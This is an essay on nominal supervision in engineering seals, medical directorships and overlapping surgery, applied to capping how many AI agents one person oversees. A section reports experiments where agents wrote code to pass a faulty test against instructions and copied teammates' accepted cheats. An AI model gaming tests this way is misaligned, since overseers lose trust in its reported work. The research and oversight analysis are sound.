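Plan stamping means sealing work the engineer did not control. Supervising from a distance is not enough by itself to count as plan stamping. The Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Notice Regarding Plan Stamping* (2025) allows supervision through communication devices, subject to conditions.

In April 2020, a California homeowner advertised on the freelancing site Upwork for help with a workshop on a steep slope, and hired a firm whose owner had no California engineering license. The plans went to the city in June with the seal of a licensed engineer who worked from his own office in another part of the state. He did not sign an agreement to serve as the firm's "Supervising Engineer" on chosen projects until August. These are allegations from the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *In the Matter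 of the Accusation Against Manouchehr Hakhamaneshi*, dated April 2023, which also alleges that the drawings were incomplete and that nothing showed the engineer had visited the site.

City reviewers sent the plans back twice with corrections. The firm's owner then resigned from the project and refunded $2,300, and the homeowner asked the engineer whose seal was on every page for help. When he didn't help, the homeowner complained to the board. In February 2024 California revoked the engineer's license for incompetence and for aiding an unlicensed engineer, but stayed the revocation and put him on probation for 35 months.

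The Minnesota Board of Architecture, Engineering, Land Surveying, Landscape Architecture, Geoscience and Interior Design's *Stipulation and Consent Order* records that outcome but concerns a different job. In 2022 the same engineer produced plans for rooftop solar panels in Minnesota from a contractor's photographs, without visiting the house. The plans were for a roof held up by trusses, but the house had rafters. They also left an 18-inch gap for firefighters where the code required 36 inches. The owner found wet attic insulation after the contractor drilled into the roof. Minnesota fined the engineer $7,000 and tied his license there to his probation in California.

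The engineer's own office made the drawings for the Minnesota job, so it wasn't plan stamping. He told the board that his office had checked the photographs against the drawings and emailed the plans back "like we normally do for all of our projects". Checking drawings against photographs can't show that the roof will bear the load.

In the US Virgin Islands, an engineer let a colleague put his seal on land surveys for official filing. Gilbert (2026), in *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, reports that the engineer had no surveyor's license, took no part in the surveys and had not visited the properties. The colleague testified that a student had generated the seal on a computer, with the engineer's name misspelled, and that the seal was embedded in the template for all his surveys. The board found no support for his claim that "everyone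 does it".

In January 2026 the board suspended both men for six months and ordered an ethics course and a year's probation. It found that the engineer had told one of its members in 2019 that he was stamping the surveys. The formal complaint came four years later from Lawrence Best, a surveyor who said that property markers were far from where they belonged. The board punished the two men for misusing a seal but declined to decide whether the surveys were accurate, saying that it needed a court's determination first.

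Sometimes the licensed person isn't involved at all. Florida's engineering board alleges in a 724-count complaint that a man used his father's seal to pass building inspections after the father died in 2018, according to ENR's *Florida Board*. In Florida's Collier County, officials received more than 400 plans with the seal of a retired architect who has dementia and lives in an assisted-living facility (Naples Press' *FBI joins probe into massive permit fraud in Collier County* (2025)). Someone posing as him attended a county hearing. These are allegations of forgery, which is a different offense from lending a seal, but they show that an office learns little from a seal unless it checks with the person named on it.

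### Medical directors who leave the clinic to its owner

A medical spa sells treatments such as injections and vitamin drips, some of which need a prescription. An owner without a medical license therefore needs a physician to act as medical director.

In July 2023 Jenifer Cleveland, 47, collapsed and died after an intravenous infusion at Luxe Med Spa in Wortham, Texas. The spa's owner, who had no license, gave her the infusion. The medical director, Michael Gallagher, was an anesthesiologist from Frisco, almost 100 miles away. His credentials allowed the owner to order the infusion, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

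The Texas Medical Board suspended Gallagher's license that October without advance notice. It found that he had failed to supervise the owner properly and that the staff were neither trained nor prepared for the complications that followed (Freestone County Times' *TMB suspends Frisco physician for med spa death*, 2023). A later order let him practice again, but only in anesthesiology, and barred him from delegating medical acts to anyone, licensed or not (Freestone County Times' *TMB restricts Frisco physician who served as medical director*).

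Irving Weekly describes further sanctions against Gallagher, including 20 monitoring cycles and an outside assessment of his skills. He must also complete the documentation required under TEFRA, the 1982 law behind Medicare's list of tasks for medical direction, for each anesthetic he directs at the same time as others. So he could apparently still direct several anesthetics at once if he recorded what he did in each. The board treated overlapping hospital cases with a record of the supervisor's involvement as a smaller risk than a single spa with no such record.

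The person giving the treatment at the spa had no license, and a patient had died. This gave the Texas board a stronger case than it would have against a physician who signs a nurse practitioner's collaboration agreement but never reviews a chart, which some states allow.

### Surgeons with two or three operating rooms

At teaching hospitals, a surgeon often has two operations under way at once, moving between the rooms while residents open and close the patients. Under its billing manual, Medicare pays the surgeon for both operations if the surgeon attends the critical portions of each and arranges for another surgeon to help when needed. Medicare doesn't pay the surgeon for three at once.

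The best-known recent case concerns James Luketich, the longtime head of heart and chest surgery at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). The US government sued him, UPMC and its physician group in September 2021. It alleged that he regularly ran as many as three complex operations at once, missed "key and critical" portions, and left patients under anesthesia for hours longer than necessary while he was elsewhere. *United States files suit against UPMC*, the announcement of the lawsuit, alleged hundreds of false claims over six years.

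The defendants agreed to pay $8.5 million in February 2023, according to the IRS's *James L. Luketich, M.D., University of Pittsburgh Medical Center* (2023). They also agreed to a corrective plan for Luketich and a year-long outside audit of his Medicare billing. In settling, the defendants did not admit liability, and the government did not concede that its claims were weak. A judge had refused to dismiss the case, but no court decided whether the allegations were true.

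UPMC maintains that the surgeon's practice complied with Medicare's requirements and that it paid to avoid "the distraction and expense of further litigation", according to WITF's *UPMC agrees to pay $8.5 million to settle fraud case* (2023). It described the operations as some of his "most complicated, team-based surgical procedures", according to CBS News, and won the right to ask Medicare how to bill for them. That suggests a real dispute about what the rules require when several surgeons share an operation. But UPMC refused to let the health department's inspector general oversee its compliance, and the inspector general responded by reserving the right to exclude it from federal health programs, according to HHS-OIG's *University of Pittsburgh Medical Center; University of Pittsburgh Physicians; and James Luketich*. Exclusion would be drastic because many Medicare patients depend on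 UPMC, so the threat may not be very credible.

A larger settlement followed in June 2024, when Baylor St. Luke's Medical Center, Baylor College of Medicine and a surgical practice in Houston agreed to pay $15 million over allegations about three heart surgeons between 2013 and 2020. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*Texas medical center institutions agree to pay $15M record settlement*), the surgeons often ran two operating rooms at once and occasionally entered a third operation. They allegedly missed the "timeout", when the whole team pauses to identify the main risks, and failed to name a backup surgeon. Some records allegedly stated that a surgeon had been present for the "entire" operation when he had not. Here too, nobody has determined liability.

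Neither settlement shows that overlapping surgery is dangerous in itself, and some studies have found it safe. In 2019, Sun, Mello and colleagues compared about 66,000 operations at eight medical centers and found no significant difference overall in deaths or complications. Overlapping operations took about half an hour longer, and high-risk patients did somewhat worse. The result for high-risk patients matters for the Houston allegations, which concerned some of the riskiest operations hospitals perform. An average across many surgeons also can't show what happens when a surgeon misses the critical portions, since a study of operating times may not record who was in the room.

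### How the cases came to light

Each of the cases below reached the authorities through a person who was harmed or who knew the work. The times given are measured from the death, the complaint, the whistleblower's lawsuit or the start of the investigation, depending on the case.

| Case | What started it | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxe Med Spa | A patient's death, July 2023 | Suspension, October 2023 | 3 months |
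| Virgin Islands surveys | A surveyor's complaint, May 2023 | Suspensions, January 2026 | 2 years 8 months |
| UPMC | A former colleague's allegations, investigated from about 2019 | Settlement, February 2023 | About 3½ years |
| Houston heart surgeons | A whistleblower's lawsuit, August 2019 | Settlement, June 2024 | 4 years 10 months |

The Texas Medical Board acted fastest, but only after a patient had died. Its emergency suspension was also a first step, while the other dates are when cases ended.

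Relying on complaints takes few resources from regulators, but it works only if someone can see the problem and has a reason to report it. The California homeowner hired the unlicensed firm in good faith and complained only when the project collapsed. Best had the expertise to notice misplaced markers, but he paid for his own lawyer and told the Virgin Islands board that its sanctions were too light. A spa customer is very unlikely to know how often the medical director visits.

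Whistleblowers can do much better under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false bills and keep part of the money recovered. The Houston whistleblower will receive $3,075,000, or 20.5% of the settlement. Jonathan D'Cunha, a surgeon who had worked at UPMC, made the Pittsburgh allegations. A colleague can tell whether a surgeon was in the room for the critical part of an operation, but a patient under anesthesia usually can't. A reward also makes it easier for a colleague to risk their career by accusing a powerful department head, though it gives them a financial interest that a court has to weigh.

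The Act applies only when someone seeks government money, so it would be little use against a private workshop or a spa whose customers pay for themselves. An employee who knew that a company's reviews of its AI agents' work were fictitious could use the same law if the company sold that work to a government that paid only for work a person had reviewed, but not if all its customers were private.

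Billing data can show an impossible workload without an informant. If a surgeon records being present throughout two operations, and the operating room's time stamps show that the operations overlapped, at least one record is false. Time stamps are less useful if the surgeon claims to have been present only for the critical portions. If two operations overlap for two hours and each has a 40-minute critical portion, the start and finish times would be the same whether the surgeon attended both portions or neither. An investigator would need to know when each critical portion took place and who was there.

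Claims data can't show whether a medical director who bills for nothing is supervising the clinic. An inspector would have to visit, ask the staff when they last saw the director, and compare their answers with the clinic's records. Reviews of finished work can also miss a lack of supervision. City officials in the California case returned the plans twice for corrections, but checking plans for errors doesn't reveal who designed them.

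### How often boards act, and what they impose

From December 2024 to November 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors disciplined seven licensees over sealing or inadequate supervision, about a quarter of all those it disciplined (*The North Carolina Bulletin*, 2025). One engineer lost his license, but he had also violated an earlier order and failed to cooperate with the investigation. The other six received reprimands and fines of $2,000 to $5,000. Five of the seven had addresses outside North Carolina. That would fit licensees selling their seals by email, but seven cases are too few to show this, and an engineer can supervise properly from another state.

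The figure is lower in Texas. At its November 2025 meeting, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors took six actions, one of them for sealing work the engineer had not supervised. That engineer, who had also aided unlicensed practice, received a two-year suspension, with the second year on probation, and a $2,000 fine. None of the six actions on the board's May 2026 list was for this offense.

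The Texas Medical Board disciplined 27 physicians at its June 2024 meeting, two of them for improper supervision or delegation (Texas Medical Board, 2024). Emergency action is much rarer. In 2020 the board received 8,927 complaints of all kinds and issued 30 temporary suspensions, according to KCEN, or about one for every 300 complaints.

These figures don't measure how common nominal supervision is. A board that took two actions in a month might have found the only two offenders in the state, or two out of hundreds. The North Carolina board's chair reports that unlicensed people are using seals fraudulently more often, and the board is considering more secure electronic seals. Those would stop forgers, but not an engineer who willingly stamps someone else's work.

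The fines are small compared with what a busy plan stamper could earn. In the earlier example, the engineer who sells 100 seals at $200 each makes $20,000 a year. North Carolina can fine an engineer at most $5,000, so one who was caught and fined every year would still keep $15,000. The main deterrent is the possible loss of the license, but most of the engineers in these cases kept theirs or lost them only for a time. California fines understaffed psychiatric hospitals for each day the violation lasts, so the fines add up and a hospital that waits for an inspector to find the violation pays much more.

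### Which cases a cap would have stopped

A limit on how many people one professional may supervise would have prevented very few of these cases. The California and Virgin Islands cases each involved one engineer and one person who needed a seal, so on the known facts they would have complied with a 1:1 limit. Luxe Med Spa also had one director and one owner, and a state limit on physician assistants or nurse practitioners would not have counted the owner, who had no license. Similarly, a company with one AI agent and one employee who approved its work without opening it would meet any cap.

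A limit on the number of documents might not have helped in Collier County either. More than 400 plans in 31 months is about 13 a month, which an architect with a small staff could plausibly produce. Officials would have learned more by phoning the architect than by counting the plans.

Three operations at once would comply with Medicare's limit of four for anesthesia but not with its limit of two for teaching surgeons. The lower limit was already in place, so if the allegations against Luketich were true, it did not stop him. The Houston surgeons mostly had two rooms, which the lower limit allows, so the case against them depended on what they did in each room.

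A cap is more useful against someone who sells supervision in bulk. Suppose a physician charges 20 clinics $1,000 a month each to be their medical director and visits none of them. A limit of four clinics would cut the physician's income from $20,000 a month to $4,000 unless the fee rose, and the other 16 clinics would need four more physicians. Their patients would be no safer if those physicians never visited either, although some physicians may take more interest in four clinics than anyone could in 20.

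The cap would also make the first physician easier to prosecute, because a board could count the physician's agreements instead of having to prove nominal supervision by reconstructing what the physician did or failed to do at each clinic. This works only if clinics must register their directors in one place. Otherwise, an inspector at any of the 20 clinics could see a valid agreement without seeing the other 19.

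## How many AI agents one person can oversee, and how agents differ from human delegates

Even a conscientious supervisor who opens every file can follow only a limited number of AI agents at once. Robotics researchers studied a similar limit in people who control several robots or drones. Their formula shows what the limit for AI agents depends on, though it doesn't give a number.

### The fan-out formula

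Researchers call the number of machines one person can manage at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a machine can run alone before its performance drops too far, and the interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes:

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

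Suppose a robot can run alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes five. While the first robot runs, the operator can help four others for five minutes each, so the operator can manage five robots.

That schedule leaves the operator no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Each robot in the example takes five of every 25 minutes, or 20% of the operator's time, so the operator can manage at most three robots and stay below 70%.

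Olsen and Wood describe in *Fan-out* how to measure the number of robots one person can control in practice. In their tests with simulated search robots, the benefit of adding robots leveled off at about eight per person, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). Olsen and Wood thought this point would vary greatly with the task. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person controlled from one to 12 drones.

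The formula also shows why more capable AI agents don't always let one person supervise more of them. Suppose a coding agent works alone for two hours and a person needs 30 minutes to review the result. The fan-out is five. If a better agent worked alone for eight hours and the review still took 30 minutes, one person could manage 17 agents. But if that agent wrote four times as much code and the review took two hours, the fan-out would still be five.

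### Waiting for a busy operator

The basic formula assumes that help arrives the moment a machine needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the first example waits five minutes for help, the fan-out drops from five to three, and with a 15-minute wait it drops to two. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, as when two patients under anesthesia need the same supervisor at once, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem.

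Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses, in an easier and a harder 30-minute session. The drones followed planned routes, and the operator had to change the plans when targets or threats changed. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

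Problems the operator had not noticed caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36% with the most automated software and by as much as 67% with the other versions. One version recommended schedule changes to prevent busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

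With only three people per version, the exact percentages are unreliable. The researchers also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the operator was doing nothing else, so an operator silently working out a solution would have counted as inattentive. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor needs good alerts at least as much as spare time. This is a difficulty with AI agents, which can produce wrong work without any sign that they need help.

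### Legal limits for drones and driverless taxis

Some governments already limit how many machines one person may control or monitor remotely:

| Rule | Most machines per person | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| United States, small drones | 1 | The basic rule for remote pilots |
| Canada, drones | 5 | Drones within sight, on a system designed for several aircraft |
| China, driverless taxis (trial guidelines) | 3 | Fully autonomous taxis in designated areas, with the city's approval |

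The American limit, set in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), also covers visual observers, who help the pilot watch the drone. The US government has proposed a new rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, companies would train their own staff, flight coordinators would monitor individual flights, and supervisors would be responsible for overall safety, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under federal review on December 3.

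Under the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025), a pilot needs a special certificate to fly more than five drones at once, or to fly more than one out of the pilot's sight. Canada can therefore allow a higher number after examining each operation.

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) base the number of vehicles one person may oversee on how autonomous the vehicles are. A taxi that is only "highly" autonomous needs a safety officer on board, as does every autonomous bus. Remote officers must be able to take control in an emergency, and their employer must retrain them promptly after any change to the driving software. The ministry issued the guidelines as a trial, so they may have changed since.

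None of these three texts explains how officials chose its limit. All the limits are low, which is understandable for machines that can injure someone within seconds. An agent that drafts reports can wait much longer for help, so these limits are a poor guide to how many such agents one person could supervise. They are more relevant to agents that take immediate and irreversible actions.

### Evidence from people who work with AI agents

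Nobody appears to have published the most useful experiment, in which people would oversee different numbers of AI agents and researchers would count the errors they missed. The best available evidence comes from software companies, where AI writes much of the code and people are supposed to review each change before it goes into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company labeled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

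The table shows how human review changed. The last column combines the shares with the growth in the total.

| Review by a person | Share before | Share after | Changes after, for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 99 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold. The number of changes that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have done as much careful review as before and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. A comment is only a rough sign of care, since a reviewer can read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

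Despite this, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. The number of reversals per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of changes. Perhaps the lost reviews had seldom caught serious errors, or AI reviewers caught them instead. AI reviewed about 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects and doesn't capture code that becomes harder to maintain. The study is good evidence that human review doesn't keep pace with AI output, but weaker evidence that this is harmless. It also didn't record how many agents each developer ran, so it can't support a particular cap.

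Other data show pressure on reviewers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Faros AI, a software analytics company, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review time was 91% longer and bug counts were 9% higher. The changes were also much larger, so reviewers had more than twice as much to read.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organizations. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The analysis found no detectable AI-written changes in that earlier period, so agents don't explain why about half of these contributors' changes already went unreviewed. The later drop is therefore better evidence of agents' effect on review than the low level is.

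Companies often respond by using AI to help review changes. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that this eliminates the difficulty of reviewing so many of them. About 79% of respondents used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but only 25% used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention. Using AI to set priorities might help more, because it could direct a supervisor to problems they would otherwise miss.

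### Differences that call for a tighter cap

The most obvious reason to let one person supervise fewer agents than human delegates is that agents work faster. Suppose a junior employee takes two hours on a task and the supervisor needs 30 minutes to review it. The supervisor can manage five such employees. If an agent finishes the same task in ten minutes and its work needs the same review, the fan-out, or number of agents the supervisor can manage, is only 1.3, so a single agent can keep the supervisor fully occupied. The company must then shorten the reviews or leave its agents idle most of the time, which wastes their speed.

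A company can also start 50 more copies of an agent in a minute. A clinic that wants 50 more physician assistants has to find, hire and pay 50 licensed people, which takes months and limits its growth whatever the law allows. Agents can start other agents without the supervisor's involvement. If a person starts five agents and each starts four more, 25 are running, although the person chose only five. Where the law requires a practice agreement, by contrast, a physician at least knows about each new assistant.

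An agent also lacks the license and career that give human delegates a reason to be careful when nobody is checking. The company and the supervisor can still face penalties, but they can prevent the agent's mistakes only by choosing it well, restricting what it can do or checking its work.

Agents that run on the same model may also fail at the same time. Suppose a supervisor has 20 agents, each with a 1% chance of needing urgent help at a given moment. If their problems are unrelated, two or more agents need help at once about 1.7% of the time, and ten or more almost never do. If a shared flaw causes all the problems, all 20 need help at once 1% of the time. The average number of problems is the same in both cases, but when all 20 agents fail together and each takes five minutes to fix separately, the last one waits 95 minutes for help. A cap based on average workload would therefore be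 much too high for agents with a shared weakness.

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could report the fault or submit honest code that failed, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the test. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated this way. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

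Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record went on to cheat. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbors. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A supervisor who rejects bad work may therefore also have to remove it from the files that other agents read.

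People also copy colleagues who break rules, so agents differ from human delegates here mainly in how fast and how far a bad example can spread. The experiments also made cheating unusually tempting, because honest code always failed, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An agent that reliably reports problems is much easier to supervise, since unnoticed problems caused most of the delay in the drone experiment.

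### Differences that call for a looser cap

Software can record everything an agent does, whereas a physician usually learns about a visit from what the assistant chose to write in the chart. Complete logs let a supervisor check an agent's work at any time and trace an error to its source. But they help only if someone reads them, and they are more useful for investigating harm than for preventing it. China's guidelines require driverless vehicles to send key data to the operator in real time and to save at least the 90 seconds before an accident, but still allow only three taxis per remote officer.

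The ability to pause work is a stronger reason for a looser cap. A company can often build an agent to stop before any step that needs approval, so waiting only delays the work, as when an anesthetic starts late. The agent has to stop before it sends a payment or deletes the only copy of a file, because stopping it afterwards can't undo either action.

A supervisor can also correct many agents at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that giving one command to several robots reduces the interaction time for each and so raises the fan-out, the number of robots one person can control. If 20 agents have misread the same instruction and each would take five minutes to correct separately, one correction might fix them all in five minutes instead of 100. The agents fail together because they share a model, but sharing a model can also make the failure quicker to fix, provided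 the supervisor recognizes the common cause and can stop them all.

Replacing an agent is easier than retraining a person with a bad habit. In Vaid's experiments, about 70% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the effect had disappeared.

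Agents that pause for approval can put a different pressure on their supervisor. If 60 agents pause and each request takes five minutes to review, the supervisor has five hours of work waiting. No one is in danger while the agents are idle, but the company loses the speed it paid for, which gives it a reason to push for faster approvals. A higher cap for agents that pause is therefore safe only if the supervisor is free to let requests wait.

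## Choosing what an agents-per-supervisor cap should count

Published proposals differ on what to count when limiting how much agent work one person oversees. Davenport would count agents and allow perhaps fewer than ten per person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, instead recommends that each organization set a maximum review load per reviewer for each level of risk and each period of time. When requests exceed the maximum, the organization would have to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

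*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI output in general. When there is persistently more output than reviewers can handle, they review it in name only, so the remedy is to limit how much reaches them. Neither work gives a number, and the Gradient Institute offers its maximum as good practice for organizations, not as a law. Still, review load is a better basis for a law than a count of agents, because supervisors are limited by how much they can review.

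### Six possible units

A cap could use any of at least six counting units:

| Unit | Similar professional rule | Records that would show compliance | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named agents | Limits on how many practice agreements a physician may have with physician assistants | A register naming each agent's supervisor | Merge several agents into one, or let one registered agent start others |
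| Running instances | Medicare's limit of four overlapping anesthetics | Start and stop times for every copy, including copies that agents start | Run fewer copies at a higher speed |
| Open tasks | Residents' limits on ongoing patients | The times when each task opened and closed | Bundle many jobs into one task |
| Actions per hour | Japan's daily limit on prescriptions per pharmacist | A time-stamped log of every action | Put many steps into one command |
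| Consequential actions awaiting a decision | The critical portions of an anesthetic, which the supervisor must attend | The times of each request and decision | Label actions as routine, or approve them unread to clear the queue |
| Minutes of review required | The federal limit on how many Pap test slides one person may screen | The action log, tested review times and supervisors' hours | Set the review times too short, or label actions as routine |

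Agents are hard to count because a company can divide the same software in many ways. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a person who asks an agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents, and it is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or 18. Kimi K2.5, an existing system that the paper cites, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. If a cap counted each such system as one agent, a supervisor with seven of them could have 700 sub-agents running.

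Arbel and colleagues want the law to sort AI systems into stable units that it can hold liable. A limit on review work needs a record linking each action to a supervisor, but it mostly doesn't require deciding where one agent ends and the next begins.

Counting running instances would include the sub-agents but would treat easy and difficult work alike. Air traffic control has the same problem. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* explains that a count of the aircraft entering a sector, or block of airspace, gives the same weight to a plane that crosses in one minute and one that stays for 20, and ignores how much attention each plane needs. Planners compensate with a buffer. If controllers can safely handle 45 aircraft an hour in smooth, level traffic, the limit might be 38 when planes arrive in waves and 30 when a seasonal airport adds many takeoffs and landings. A cap on running agents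 would need a similar buffer for difficult work, which would make it needlessly strict when the work was easy.

Open tasks and actions vary even more. "Pay this month's invoices" could be one task or 300, and a single command can read one page or delete a thousand files. A limit on decisions waiting in the queue comes closer to the supervisor's workload, but a supervisor can meet it at any moment by approving everything, so it would reward the behavior it was meant to prevent.

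### Calculating the minutes

Suppose an agent takes six actions an hour, 20% of them need review, and each review takes five minutes. The agent needs 6 × 0.2 × 5 = 6 minutes of review an hour. A supervisor with 42 minutes an hour for reviews can cover seven agents.

The 42-minute figure comes from air traffic control. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates flights across Europe, treats a sector as full when the controller's recorded tasks take 70% of working time, or 42 minutes an hour, according to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*. The other 18 minutes are for recovery and work that EUROCONTROL's model can't record as separate tasks, such as watching the radar screen. The drone research also used 70% as the point beyond which operators performed worse.

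EUROCONTROL chose 70% by adjusting its model alongside real-time simulations, but other authorities may use different figures. An anonymous participant in a workshop held by ICAO (2025), the United Nations aviation agency, wrote that Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60% and the United States uses 90%. In the example, a supervisor could oversee six agents at 60% and nine at 90%. A regulator would therefore have to test the 42-minute limit on people who review agents' work.

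The number of agents changes when their speed or reliability does. The table keeps each review at five minutes:

| Situation | Review needed per agent, each hour | Agents within 42 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Six actions an hour, 20% need review | 6 minutes | 7 |
| Twelve actions an hour, 20% need review | 12 minutes | 3 |
| Twelve actions an hour, 10% need review | 6 minutes | 7 |
| Six actions an hour, all need review | 30 minutes | 1 |

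When the agents double their speed, a cap on review minutes lowers the number of agents allowed from seven to three, because it counts the additional work. A cap of seven agents would still allow seven, although they would now need 84 minutes of review an hour. To keep up within 42 minutes, the supervisor would have to cut each review from five minutes to two and a half, and doing so would not break the law.

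The calculation must use the time a proper review requires, not the time supervisors actually take. Otherwise, a supervisor who hurried would seem to have room for more agents. A company could find the required time by giving trained reviewers different amounts of time to check actions with known errors. If, for example, they caught 95% of the errors with eight minutes per action, 94% with five and 80% with three, five minutes would be a reasonable standard for that kind of action. Other kinds may take longer to review, and a change to a bank's payment software might need 40 minutes.

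### A limit on review work that already exists

American law has limited a similar kind of work for decades. Laboratory workers called cytotechnologists screen Pap test slides for abnormal cells, which can be early signs of cervical cancer. Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Screening 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide, and someone who screens for four hours may do only 50.

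The laboratory must also set a limit for each screener, based on tested accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. It has to record how many slides each person examined and how long they spent doing it.

Screening slides and checking a delegate's work both involve looking for an occasional problem in a long series of mostly normal items, and in both it is easy to hurry without anyone noticing. The jobs differ in that nobody has examined a slide before the screener does.

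The limit came from a 1988 law that followed newspaper reports of "Pap mills", where screeners had an incentive to rush. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist quoted in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), says officials chose the number without scientific backing. Her expert opinion, which is not a measurement, is that the limit still helped improve quality, since some screeners had previously had quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

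Automation complicated the count. In 2003, regulators approved a device that picks out 22 areas of each slide for the screener to check. The screener must examine the whole slide only if any of those areas looks abnormal. A slide now counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if a full review follows.

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested what happens when people using this device speed up. Over eight weeks, three screeners in Indiana worked at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, and then toward a target about 15% higher. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

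| Measure | Usual pace | Fastest period |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides that got a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |

These figures imply that the screeners found about nine abnormal slides a day at their usual pace and ten at the faster one. If the slides in both periods were similar, they should have found about 12 a day at the faster pace. The screeners told the researchers that they had begun to ignore subtle signs that would normally prompt a full review. The sample was only three people, but Elsheikh (2015) reports similar results from a second study of three screeners using a different device.

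The screeners' accuracy fell in the fastest period, even though their average workload was within the legal limit. By today's counting method, they averaged about 83 slides a day, and the limit for the 6.7 hours they spent screening would be about 84.

The counting method also gives screeners a reason to skip full reviews. A full review triples a slide's count from 0.5 to 1.5, so a screener near the limit can finish more slides by doing fewer full reviews. The American Society of Cytopathology has recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per screener and fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the percentage with abnormal cells if that is higher. A cap on review minutes for AI agents would need a similar minimum, or companies could add agents by deciding that fewer actions needed review.

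### A model rule

A rule for AI agents could combine a limit on review time with features of the other professional rules:

1. No supervisor may have more than 42 minutes of required review fall due in any hour.
2. The company may not average this limit over a shift or across a team.
3. The supervisor must personally approve every consequential action before the agent takes it.
4. A person must review everything else a new agent changes. The company may move to checking samples only after that version of the agent has passed tests, and must test each new version again.
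5. A qualified reserve reviewer must be available when several agents need a decision at once. If nobody is free, the agents wait.
6. The company must log every action, request and decision, and open the logs to inspectors.

The 42 minutes is a maximum. As with Pap tests, the company should set a lower limit for anyone who misses too many errors, and the rule should forbid employers to use the maximum as a target. Both protections can be weak in practice. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the highest limit the law allows, according to Paxton. The three screeners in Indiana set themselves a quota after the researchers told them there was none.

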